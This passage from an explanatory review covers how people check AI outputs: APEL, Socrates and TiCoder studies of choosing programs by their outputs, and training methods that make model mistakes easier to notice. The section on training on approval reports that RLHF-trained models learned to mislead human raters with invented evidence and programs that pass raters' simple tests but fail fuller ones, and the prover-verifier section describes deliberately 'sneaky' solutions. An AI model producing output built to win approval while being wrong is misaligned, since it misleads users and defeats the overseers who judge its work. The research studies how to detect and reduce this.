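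The study suggests that an unaided committee is a better source of a second opinion than another model. Sonnet answered 67.0 percent of the test questions correctly. Someone who always chose correctly between two answers would have scored 74.9 percent with Sonnet's and Gemini's, and 79.1 percent with Sonnet's and an unaided committee's. The committees were less accurate than either model, but they shared fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

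Nobody has yet found a dependable way to choose automatically between a person's answer and a model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever was better overall. They suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their answer before they see the model's. The doctors who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's recommendation gained no clear benefit from it, so the second idea needs testing.

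### Choices of taste

Suppose the salon owner asks an image generator for a picture for her booking page, and it returns four in a grid. She may prefer one even when none of them contains a mistake. If she wants the picture she likes best, her preference largely determines the right choice, and she needs no expertise to make it.

The odds are much better here. If she would be happy with any given picture only 30 percent of the time, and the pictures differ enough for us to treat her reactions as independent, the chance that she likes at least one of the four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. She will recognise a picture she likes, so her chance of choosing one can be close to 76 percent. Shared flaws still lower that chance, and four nearly identical pictures in a style she dislikes are no better than one.

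Looking at four pictures also takes little time. Lee and colleagues suggest that several images are easier to compare than several texts, speech recordings or videos, although they didn't test this. Short texts can be quick to compare too, like the fifty marketing ideas in Benedict Evans's example.

A person's preference settles which answer is better only for that person. The original users in the preference dataset could simply say which of two replies they preferred, but the raters had to guess what someone else had preferred. On the test questions, unaided committees guessed correctly 46.1 percent of the time and Sonnet 53.4 percent. Both scores are close to chance, though the missing conversations must have made the task harder. The salon owner has a similar problem if the picture is meant to attract customers half her age, because she has to guess what they would like.

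Many requests also mix taste with fact. If a salon owner asks for four designs for her booking page, she can choose the layout and colours by looking. But the design she likes best might have a button that fails on some phones, and she won't find out unless she tries it. If all four designs wrongly state that the salon opens on Mondays, comparing them won't reveal the mistake, and she may overlook it because she is concentrating on how the pages look.

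## Experiments in which non-programmers choose a program by its output

Suppose the salon owner asks a coding tool to remove duplicates from her mailing list. One candidate program keeps a single copy of each name. Another deletes every name that appears more than once, so a customer she entered twice is no longer on the list. She can't read either program. But if the tool runs both on the list "Ann, Ben, Ann", the first returns "Ann, Ben" and the second returns "Ben", and she can see at once which she wants.

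That list is a *distinguishing input*: candidate programs give different results on it, so choosing a result rules some programs out. A list without repeated names wouldn't distinguish the two programs, because both would return it unchanged. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses a similar request, about a list of numbers, to show that a program can fit the words of a request and still not do what the user meant.

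A distinguishing input reduces the checking a user has to do. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who missed the merged gym classes had to think of the back-to-back case themselves. If a tool also had a candidate program that kept such classes apart, it could find the case automatically and show both timetables. The user wouldn't have to suspect a mistake or know where to look for it. She wouldn't have to repair it either, because choosing a timetable also selects the program that produces it.

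People who chose among written answers often picked a wrong one that came with plausible reasons. A timetable may be easier to judge on its merits because it comes with no argument in its favour.

### Previews in Sketch-n-Sketch

Sketch-n-Sketch, a programming tool from the University of Chicago, offered an early form of this choice. Its users can edit a program's output, and the tool finds changes to the code that would produce the edit. *Bidirectional Evaluation with Direct Manipulation* (Mayer, Kunčak and Chugh, 2018) describes a developer who types "Phoenix" into the Arizona row of a table of American states and their capitals. One possible change adds "Phoenix" to Arizona's data. Another adds it to the comma that the program prints between each city and state. When she hovers over the second option, a preview shows "Phoenix" in every row, so she rejects it.

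Hempel, Lubin and Chugh (2019) used the same kind of preview for drawings in *Sketch-n-Sketch*. If a designer asks the tool to make two lines the same colour, it can offer a version in each colour. But the tool sometimes offered many options that were hard to tell apart. For example, linking the colours of two lines that already match changes the code but not the picture.

A preview shows only the output on the user's screen, so two programs that produce the same output there look identical, however much they differ elsewhere. Both versions of the tool were also designed for programmers. The researchers tested them by building examples themselves (ten in 2018 and sixteen in 2019), so the papers don't show how often users would choose well.

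### How APEL finds a question to ask

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a system called APEL that searches for an input on which the candidate programs give different outputs. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, wrote the programs in SQL, the standard database query language. The researchers wanted to label training data without paying programmers, so the participants judged queries for other people's questions rather than their own.

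One of the requests was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. APEL used Codex to write about 4,000 queries for each request, with 200 different prompts, and discarded those that didn't run. Many of the rest were the same query written differently, so APEL ran them on 1,000 random databases, merged those that always gave the same results, and kept the 16 largest groups as its candidates. It used each group's share of the sample as its starting probability of being right.

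Two candidates for the pet request look almost alike. One lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns every name on both lists. The other looks for individual students who have both pets. Zhong and colleagues point out that even an expert would struggle to spot the mistake by reading the code.

The mistake shows up in a database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. Neither has both, but the query that compares first names returns "Alice". If we add a student called Ben who has both pets, so that the right answer isn't an empty list, that query returns "Alice, Ben" and the query that compares students returns "Ben".

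APEL shows a participant the request, the small database and the differing results, with "none of the above" as a further option. It then updates the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. If s is a candidate, i the database, s(i) the result of running s on i, and r the participant's response, then

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) × p(r | s(i))

In words, a candidate becomes more probable if the participant's response is one we would expect were that candidate right. APEL initially assumed that participants know the right result 70 percent of the time and otherwise pick an option at random. With three options, they would then choose the right one 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Suppose Codex favours the faulty query by 60 to 40, and the participant chooses "Ben":

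| Candidate | Result shown | Probability before | Chance of the response "Ben" if this candidate is right | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares first names | Alice, Ben | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| Compares students | Ben | 40% | 80% | 84% |

The faulty query loses most of its probability but keeps some, in case the participant made a mistake. A second response that supports the correct query just as strongly would raise that query's probability to 98 percent. APEL stops asking a participant once a candidate's probability passes 90 percent, or after three questions.

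To choose the database, APEL needs a measure of how much a question is likely to teach it. It uses entropy, which is highest when all candidates are equally probable and zero when one is certain:

H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The *expected information gain* of a database is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, weighting each possible response by how likely it is:

IG(i) = H(p) − E[H(p after the response)]

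In the pet example, the question reduces the entropy from 0.97 bits to an average of 0.54, a gain of 0.43. If the participant never made mistakes, the gain would be 0.97. Asking about a database in which every student has a different first name would gain nothing, because both queries would return the same result.

APEL searches for the database of at most 30 records with the greatest expected information gain. It generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and then repeatedly deletes 5 percent of the records. If a deletion loses information, it tries up to 20 different deletions and keeps the best. This method doesn't guarantee the best database, but it works for ordinary SQL.

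Zhong and colleagues found that an informative database could still confuse people if it placed the United States in Asia or gave two people the same name. APEL therefore tries to avoid such oddities and relaxes its rules only when it can't find a question otherwise. It may have to relax them for the pet request, because the two candidates differ only when students share a first name.

### Eleven students and 240 requests

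Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and weren't studying computer science. After watching a 12-minute video, the students worked through requests in batches of 30, and each batch took one to two hours. On average, 2.5 students answered questions about each of the 240 requests, and APEL pooled their responses.

| Share of requests with the right query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
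|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most probable query | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Students using APEL | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Original expert annotators | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Right query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students, who were not programmers, raised Codex's accuracy from 59 to 75 percent, matching the accuracy of the database experts who originally wrote queries for these requests. That gain already accounts for any correct queries lost to the students' mistaken responses.

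The comparison with the experts needs some care because two of the researchers produced the reference answers by using APEL themselves, and corrected 61 of the experts' 240 queries in the process. The experts' 75 percent is the share that the researchers left unchanged. The researchers examined cases where APEL's questions exposed a disagreement, so an expert's mistake that APEL never exposed would have stayed in the reference answers. The experts had also worked without a list of candidates, and their dataset favoured short queries to make it easier for models to learn. However, the researchers kept the original query whenever a request was ambiguous, and the dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

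A non-programmer, such as a salon owner, could catch some of the experts' mistakes. One expert's query for the youngest person returned only one name even if two people were equally young. Another was supposed to list every singer with their number of concerts, but left out singers who had given none. These mistakes are easy to miss in the code but obvious when the query is run on a small example, such as three singers, one of whom has never performed.

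Pooling and weighting the students' responses made a large difference. The students chose the right option only 72 percent of the time. When the researchers instead took the responses of one randomly chosen student for each request and eliminated every query that conflicted with them, accuracy was 67 percent. A person using the system alone might therefore see only about half of the gain.

The students could not have raised accuracy above 88 percent, because for the other 12 percent of requests the right query wasn't among the 16 candidates. Their choices raised accuracy by 16 of the 29 percentage points between Codex's own accuracy and that ceiling.

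### Why the inputs have to be tiny

In a simulation with a user who always answered correctly, the databases that APEL used for a request contained about 10 records in total, while the sample databases supplied with the dataset contained 33,295 on average. A single question was less informative when it used a tiny database, bringing accuracy to 81 percent, whereas one about a full database would have brought it to 86 percent. But no one can work out the right answer from 33,000 rows by eye. With up to three questions about tiny databases, accuracy reached 91 percent.

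The number of records is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some of the students' questions required adding 170,115 and 50,456, and some students found the task so boring that they wouldn't do it again. Others lost time on vague requests, such as one to count Kyle's friends when the database contained two Kyles. A salon owner would have an advantage with such requests because she would know which person she meant.

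A less obvious problem is that APEL can show users inputs that can't occur in reality. A query that sorts people by date of birth, earliest first, gives the same order as one that sorts them by age, oldest first. APEL can still distinguish the two queries by generating people whose ages don't match their birth dates. The user then has to work through an impossible table to resolve a difference that would never affect her.

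Finding one small database could also take several minutes of computing, so Zhong and colleagues prepared the questions in advance. A product that answers new requests would need a faster search.

### Socrates describes a situation in words

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) replaced the concrete example with a multiple-choice question about how the program should behave. A user of their tool, Socrates, might read about a table that lists the same customer in several rows, then choose whether the result should have one row per customer, one per customer and date, or one per original row.

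They define a query as

Q = (φ, ψ₁, …, ψₖ)

where φ is a *precondition* that describes the situation, and each ψ is a *postcondition* that describes a possible result. A query is valid if every candidate program matches exactly one of the results. When the user picks a result, Socrates discards all the programs that don't match it.

A good query rules out many programs whichever answer the user gives. If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ the set that matches answer i, the query's *disambiguation power* is

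DP(Q) = 1 − max |Hᵢ| / |H|

With 12 candidates and three answers that match four each, any answer eliminates at least eight candidates. If one answer matches ten and the other two match one each, the user might eliminate only two. Socrates scores a question by its disambiguation power minus a penalty for complicated wording, since a question that the user misunderstands is worse than no question. To keep the search manageable, it chooses the situation first and then the possible answers. A language model then translates the result from logic into English.

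The paper's main example involves a different Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means, but in that photo she is also blonde, smiling and furthest to the left. Socrates therefore asks about an imaginary photo. In it, Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost, person X is smiling and leftmost but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost. The candidates would treat this photo differently:

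| Candidate program | Faces left unblurred |
|---|---|
| Blur every face except Alice's | Alice |
| Blur every face that isn't smiling | Alice and X |
| Blur every face without blonde hair | Alice and Y |
| Blur every face except the leftmost | X |

The options are "only Alice", "Alice and X", "Alice and Y" and "none of the above". Each matches one of these four programs, so any answer rules out the other three. Alice can answer without finding a suitable photo or marking the faces in it, and the tool doesn't have to generate a picture that meets all the conditions.

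### Perfect answers and real ones

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks: reorganising tables and other structured data, editing images, or searching for images. Socrates found the right program every time. Two earlier methods, SampleSy and LearnSy, did so on 77.5 and 76.2 percent of the data tasks, and another, SmartLabel, on 85.5 percent of the image tasks. These earlier methods ask the user for the right output on inputs from a fixed collection until all the remaining candidate programs give the same outputs on that collection. Most of their failures came from programs that behaved differently on an input outside the collection.

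The test was easier for every method than working with real users would be, because the right program was always among the candidates and a simulated user answered every question correctly. In APEL's human experiment, the right query was missing from the candidates for 12 percent of requests.

A separate experiment measured how well real people answered. The 18 participants were undergraduate and graduate students in computer science, all with programming experience, so the results are weak evidence about non-programmers. They answered Socrates's multiple-choice questions for some tasks and, for others, produced the right output for a given input, as the earlier methods require.

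| Answers that were right | Multiple choice | Producing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Other structured data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching for images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All tasks | 88.5% | 64.1% |

Participants were clearly more accurate with multiple choice, and took about as long. When they had to produce the output, they miscounted entries in a table or overlooked a half-hidden bicycle in the background of a photo. But Socrates's questions both gave people options and described a situation in words instead of showing a concrete case. We can't tell from the experiment which change helped, or whether Socrates's descriptions are easier to judge than the concrete results that APEL's students chose between.

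Users who answer 88.5 percent of questions correctly could still often lose the right program. Socrates needed between four and six questions per task on average, and a wrong answer always eliminates the right program, because that program matches only the right answer. If mistakes are independent, someone who answers four questions gets them all right only 61 percent of the time (0.885⁴), compared with the 100 percent that Socrates achieved with perfect answers. Lowering a program's probability instead of deleting it, as APEL does, would give users a chance to recover from a mistake.

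### TiCoder turns examples into tests

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities, asks programmers to approve or reject tests. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a function that should accept two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The model writes several versions of the function and some tests, and TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards the versions that accept it.

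TiCoder prefers tests that split the candidates evenly. If G⁺ is the set of programs that pass a test and G⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. The rule ignores programs that crash, which can lead to pointless questions. In one case, TiCoder's top-ranked test called a function with an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11, or 0.73, but the function had no correct output for an empty list, so the user's reply couldn't rule out any programs.

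Fakhoury and colleagues tried the tool on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities (Lahiri later described all 15 as professional developers). Each participant did three tasks and said which suggested program, if any, was correct in each. In one task, they saw a plain list of five candidates, four of them faulty. In another, they first approved or rejected two tests, and in the third they instead typed the correct output for each of two tests.

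Participants judged the code correctly 40 percent of the time with the plain list and 84 percent when they approved or rejected tests. When they typed the output, they were correct 64 percent of the time, which wasn't significantly better than with the plain list. Both versions of TiCoder reduced the mental effort that participants reported, and neither took significantly longer than the plain list.

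The researchers had chosen each test to catch one or two of the faulty programs, so the experiment shows what good tests can do rather than how often a model writes them. Participants still had to choose among the three or four remaining programs, which they could read and run. A non-programmer would find that choice much harder.

One task also shows how the way a question is asked can affect the answer. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who typed the answer themselves put 3. Seeing the right answer probably helped people recognise it. If the test had wrongly shown 3, some might have approved that too.

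If a user approves an incorrect test, TiCoder deletes every program that gives the right result, leaving only faulty ones that pass the test. She could still reject the whole list, but the test she approved would make those programs look right. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure, which prevents guesses but doesn't help when a user is confident and wrong.

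When a simulated user answered every question correctly, most of the benefit came from the first question. On one set of Python tasks, a single program from an early version of GPT-4 was right 67 percent of the time. One yes-or-no answer raised this to 82 percent, and four more raised it only to 84. This suggests that a product should ask only one or two well-chosen questions, especially since each extra question gives a real user another chance to eliminate the right program by mistake.

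### When every candidate shares the mistake

A distinguishing input exists only if the candidates differ. If all of them ignore refunds, no refund will distinguish them, so the tool would show the user one only by accident. If she happened to see a wrong total, she could choose "none of the above".

Better models may make this limit more important. On the same Python tasks, a single program from OpenAI's older code-davinci-002 was right 48 percent of the time, and at least one of its 100 programs was right on 90 percent of the tasks. For GPT-4-turbo, the figures were 70 and 87 percent. Always choosing a correct program when there was one would therefore have added 42 percentage points for the older model but only 17 for GPT-4-turbo.

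One possible remedy is to add deliberately faulty programs to the list. APEL did something similar for a different reason. It gave a little probability to versions of its queries with a condition removed, so that it would choose databases on which the condition affected the result. A tool could likewise create a version of the billing program that ignores refunds and look for an input that separates it from the others. If every real candidate also ignores refunds, the altered version will behave no differently, which is a sign that none of them handles refunds. But a person or a model first has to think of refunds as something that could go wrong.

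### When the important input never appears

APEL merges queries that agree on 1,000 random databases. If two queries differ only in a very unusual case, it treats them as one, so users never choose between them. A limit of 30 records also keeps users from catching mistakes that appear only in large databases.

Socrates avoids much of this problem by analyzing whole classes of inputs. This requires a precise mathematical description of what each program does, which Barnaby and colleagues supplied for small languages designed for particular jobs. Even for these languages, they examined repeated steps only up to a fixed number of repetitions, and they checked by hand that the final programs were right.

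A booking app is far harder to describe than a query or a photo filter. Its input can be a sequence of events, such as two customers pressing "Book" for the same slot within a second of each other. The salon owner could easily say what should happen next, and a tool could show her the resulting calendars. But the tool would have to generate that sequence and simulate it in every version of the app. Lahiri also warns that sampling enough alternative programs becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

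She also has to know the right result. She can say whether a customer who cancels exactly 24 hours ahead should pay the cancellation fee, because she sets the policy. But she may not know how much tax the app should add when a customer pays half of a bill with a gift voucher. Two clearly displayed totals wouldn't help her then, and she could eliminate the right program by guessing.

### Properties that don't show on the screen

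Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that APEL evaluates a program only by its output for each input. It can't distinguish a fast query from a slow one, or maintainable code from unmaintainable code. None of the experiments with APEL, Socrates and TiCoder measured security.

Suppose one version of the booking app has the rule that keeps customers out of each other's bookings, and another lacks it. A request from Ben's account for Ann's booking is then a distinguishing input. If the tool sent that request to both versions and showed the owner the replies, she could say without reading any code that Ben shouldn't see Ann's telephone number. So a non-programmer can catch some security mistakes, provided that the tool tries what an intruder might try and at least one candidate responds correctly.

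Other security mistakes would remain hidden even then. If one version stores customers' passwords in readable form and another scrambles them, both will let Ann log in and keep Ben out, and the difference will matter only when someone steals the database. The tool could show the owner the stored passwords, but she would need to know why readable ones are dangerous. She might well prefer them, since they would let her help customers who forget their passwords.

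## Training experiments: models whose mistakes are easier to see

Distinguishing inputs, source passages and warnings don't change which mistakes a model makes. Developers can also train a model to make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10 answers in 100 wrong, but users notice eight of the first model's mistakes and only three of the second's. The models would get the same score on a benchmark, but users would miss two wrong answers from the first and seven from the second.

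A common training method can push a model towards mistakes that are harder to notice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the original model until it earns high predicted ratings. A rater who misses a mistake gives the wrong answer a good rating. The training therefore discourages only the mistakes that raters notice, and it rewards anything that makes a wrong answer look right.

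### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small models to answer questions about a long text and to write short programs. For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the text, but it was far too long to read in that time. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

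The researchers tried two sources of reward for the questions: a model of how people had rated similar arguments, and a model of general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few ratings of programs to do the same for code. People in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

Raters approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

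| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, rewarded by ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, rewarded by general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters didn't know which version they were judging. They tried at least as hard with the trained one, spending slightly longer on its programs and writing slightly more tests for them.

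The trained models' arguments contradicted themselves less often and used invented evidence that raters found more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious slips that raters looked for first. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 27 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

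When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead, accuracy rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made the outputs misleading. The models were small and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. But the simple tests used for the flawed reward resemble the checks that a hurried user makes, and training on them produced programs that were good at passing them.

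### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions harder for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models, according to OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*.

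Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train a large model to write solutions that a much weaker model could judge. They first trained the weaker model, the *verifier*, with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the large model, the *prover*, in two roles. In both, it earned a reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. They then trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions, and repeated the process for several rounds.

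One sneaky solution shows what the verifier had to learn to catch. Two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution's only mistake is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier's scores. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and more of them were correct. A pilot study, which the researchers say had design flaws, found that people got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions. Another pilot found no significant improvement in people's judgements when the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether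 or not its solutions were correct.

Training the model to write clearer solutions made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The model trained to be both correct and checkable solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, and it worked poorly when the verifier was very small or as large as the prover.

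Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model solves the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of test problems and the translator on 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a model trained with Kirchner and colleagues' method. Kim and Lee acknowledge that that model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the gap.

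They didn't test whether people could check the rewritten solutions. A translator that keeps the answer also keeps wrong answers, so it helps a user only if the rewriting exposes the mistake. A fluent rewriting could also hide the mistake, as the explanations in earlier experiments often did.

### Obvious and elusive mistakes

Two studies from 2026 began by measuring which mistakes people notice. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026), a model described photographs in detail and guessed at anything unclear. The researchers then showed 40 volunteers short descriptions, most of which were either correct or wrong in a single word. The volunteers had 15 seconds to find the wrong word or pass the description as correct. Five people judged each description, giving 4,470 judgements.

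If at least four of the five found the wrong word, the researchers classed the mistake as *obvious*. They classed it as *elusive* if at most two found it, or if three found it but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For one photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky, everybody rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only one in five rejected the claim that the boat was made of wood. The median response to the second claim took 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted it without looking closely.

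The researchers then tried to change how three small models, without being retrained, handled each kind of mistake. As a model processes text and images, it represents them as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for descriptions with obvious mistakes and subtracted the average for correct descriptions. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that tends to accompany obvious mistakes. They found a direction for elusive mistakes in the same way.

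While the model ran, they removed part of its activations along one of these directions. If x is a list of activations and r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activations are

x′ = x − α r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx measures how far x points along the direction r̂, and α sets what fraction of that component to remove. If x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then α = 1 gives (0, 4) and α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). The researchers used values of α between 0.7 and 0.9.

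To measure the effect, they asked each model whether a description matched its photograph, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as the possible answers. The table shows how much the probability of a wrong verdict changed, in percentage points:

| Model and direction removed | Obvious mistakes | Elusive mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 |
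| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 |

For every model in the table, one direction worked better than the other on both obvious and elusive mistakes. The researchers' conclusion that each direction works best on its own kind of mistake therefore holds only in relative terms. Removing the elusive direction always reduced the two kinds more evenly than removing the obvious direction did, and in LLaVA it reduced elusive mistakes slightly more than obvious ones.

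Most of the smallest model's improvement came from answering "uncertain" instead of giving a wrong verdict. With the obvious direction removed, its correct verdicts on obvious mistakes rose by only 6 points. The "uncertain" answers could still help a user by showing her where to look. Scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability fell by at most 2.2 points, and LLaVA's hardly changed.

The study shows that the models became better at rejecting false descriptions. Nobody tested the altered models' outputs on people, so despite its title, the study doesn't show that the remaining mistakes became easier for people to see.

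### Penalising the mistakes that people miss

Which mistakes a developer removes matters as much as how many. Suppose a model makes 10 obvious and 10 elusive mistakes, and people notice nine-tenths of the obvious ones and three-tenths of the elusive ones. (These rates are invented.) Removing five mistakes has very different results depending on the kind:

| | Mistakes | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
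| Before training | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 |
| Five obvious mistakes removed | 15 | 7.5 (50%) | 7.5 |
| Five elusive mistakes removed | 15 | 10.5 (70%) | 4.5 |

Several of the same researchers built this idea into training in November. For *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,728 questions about photographs, in which a model had to verify a claim, answer a question about the picture or correct a false description. Of these, 1,114 had obvious mistakes, 715 had elusive ones and 899 had none. Sixty-five volunteers had 20 seconds to judge each item, and five people judged each one.

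If a is the share of people who judged an item correctly, its weight is

w = 1 − a

For one photograph, everyone rejected a claim about a toy gun that wasn't there, so that claim's weight is 0. Only 40 percent rejected a claim that a child's dummy was a blue sweet, so that claim's weight is 0.6.

During training, a right answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns

−(λ/p) × w

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and p is the share of training questions with human results. If λ/p is 0.5, a wrong answer about the dummy costs 0.3 and one about the toy gun costs nothing beyond the lost reward. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, so the model can't gain by replacing right answers with obvious mistakes.

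The model answers each question eight times, and training favours answers that score above the average of the eight. The penalty multiplies the gap between right and wrong answers by 1 + (λ/p)w, which is 1.3 for the dummy. The model therefore learns more from questions that easily fool people.

A fixed λ might be too weak early in training or too strong later, so the researchers let it adjust itself. They defined the model's risk as the average, over the questions with human results, of w times the chance of a wrong answer, and set a budget δ that the risk should not exceed. After each round, they updated a running average of the risk, L, giving the old value a weight of 80 percent and the new measurement 20 percent. They then changed λ by

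0.1 × (L − δ)

and kept it between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.10 and a running average of 0.15, λ rises by 0.005. Once the risk falls below the budget, λ falls too.

The researchers trained the models with DAPO, an existing method that discards any question the model answers correctly all eight times or wrongly all eight times, because those answers give it nothing to compare. They measured risk before discarding any questions, so that they would not ignore the ones the model always gets wrong. Measuring it afterwards lowered accuracy on elusive mistakes by 2 to 9 points.

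| Accuracy on test questions | All | Obvious mistakes | Elusive mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 57.5% | 50.5% | 27.9% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 70.0% | 76.6% | 44.5% |
| With the adaptive penalty | 72.8% | 77.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 66.9% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 77.8% | 82.6% | 58.9% |
| With the adaptive penalty | 78.3% | 82.9% | 64.7% |
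| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, before training | 60.7% | 53.4% | 32.7% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 77.3% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| With the adaptive penalty | 79.0% | 82.0% | 65.1% |

The adaptive penalty didn't reduce accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, and it improved results on elusive mistakes by 6 to 10 points. A fixed penalty did slightly better overall on the two Qwen models, by 0.9 and 0.5 points, but worse on elusive mistakes. Scores on two general benchmarks also held up. Training aimed to keep risk within a budget but didn't guarantee it. A budget of 0.10 worked best of those the researchers tried, but all three models exceeded it on the test questions.

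This study returned to using human participants, which the April study had not done. The researchers had three versions of LLaVA describe the same photographs and told them to guess boldly about unclear details. They collected 100 false sentences from each version and mixed in a few true ones. Ten people judged whether each sentence matched its photograph, without knowing which version had produced it.

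| Version of LLaVA | False sentences detected | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| With the adaptive penalty | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

Training for accuracy alone made the model more accurate but made its remaining mistakes harder to notice. Training with the penalty made the model even more accurate, and people noticed more of its mistakes. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can raise the detection rate without lowering accuracy.

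It is still a small test of one model. Only about one sentence in eleven was true, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent, and the researchers don't report how often people rejected the true ones. They also asked the model for bold guesses to produce mistakes, and a model that guesses less might make different ones.

### What users' corrections add

Users' corrections already give chatbot products another source of information about mistakes. Some earlier research found these corrections too noisy to be useful, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that researchers had measured the results poorly.

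The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and had another model add four kinds of mistake to them. One answer gave a database command for deleting inactive accounts, and the altered version left out the condition, so it would delete every account. They then asked two models to improve the altered answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix the mistake. They did the same with 1,000 answers from real conversations in which users had complained.

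| Problems that the revision resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted mistakes, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even a comment that only said the answer was wrong raised the success rate on planted mistakes by about 3 points for the stronger model and 10 for the weaker one. A comment that also identified the problem raised it by about 6 and 17 points.

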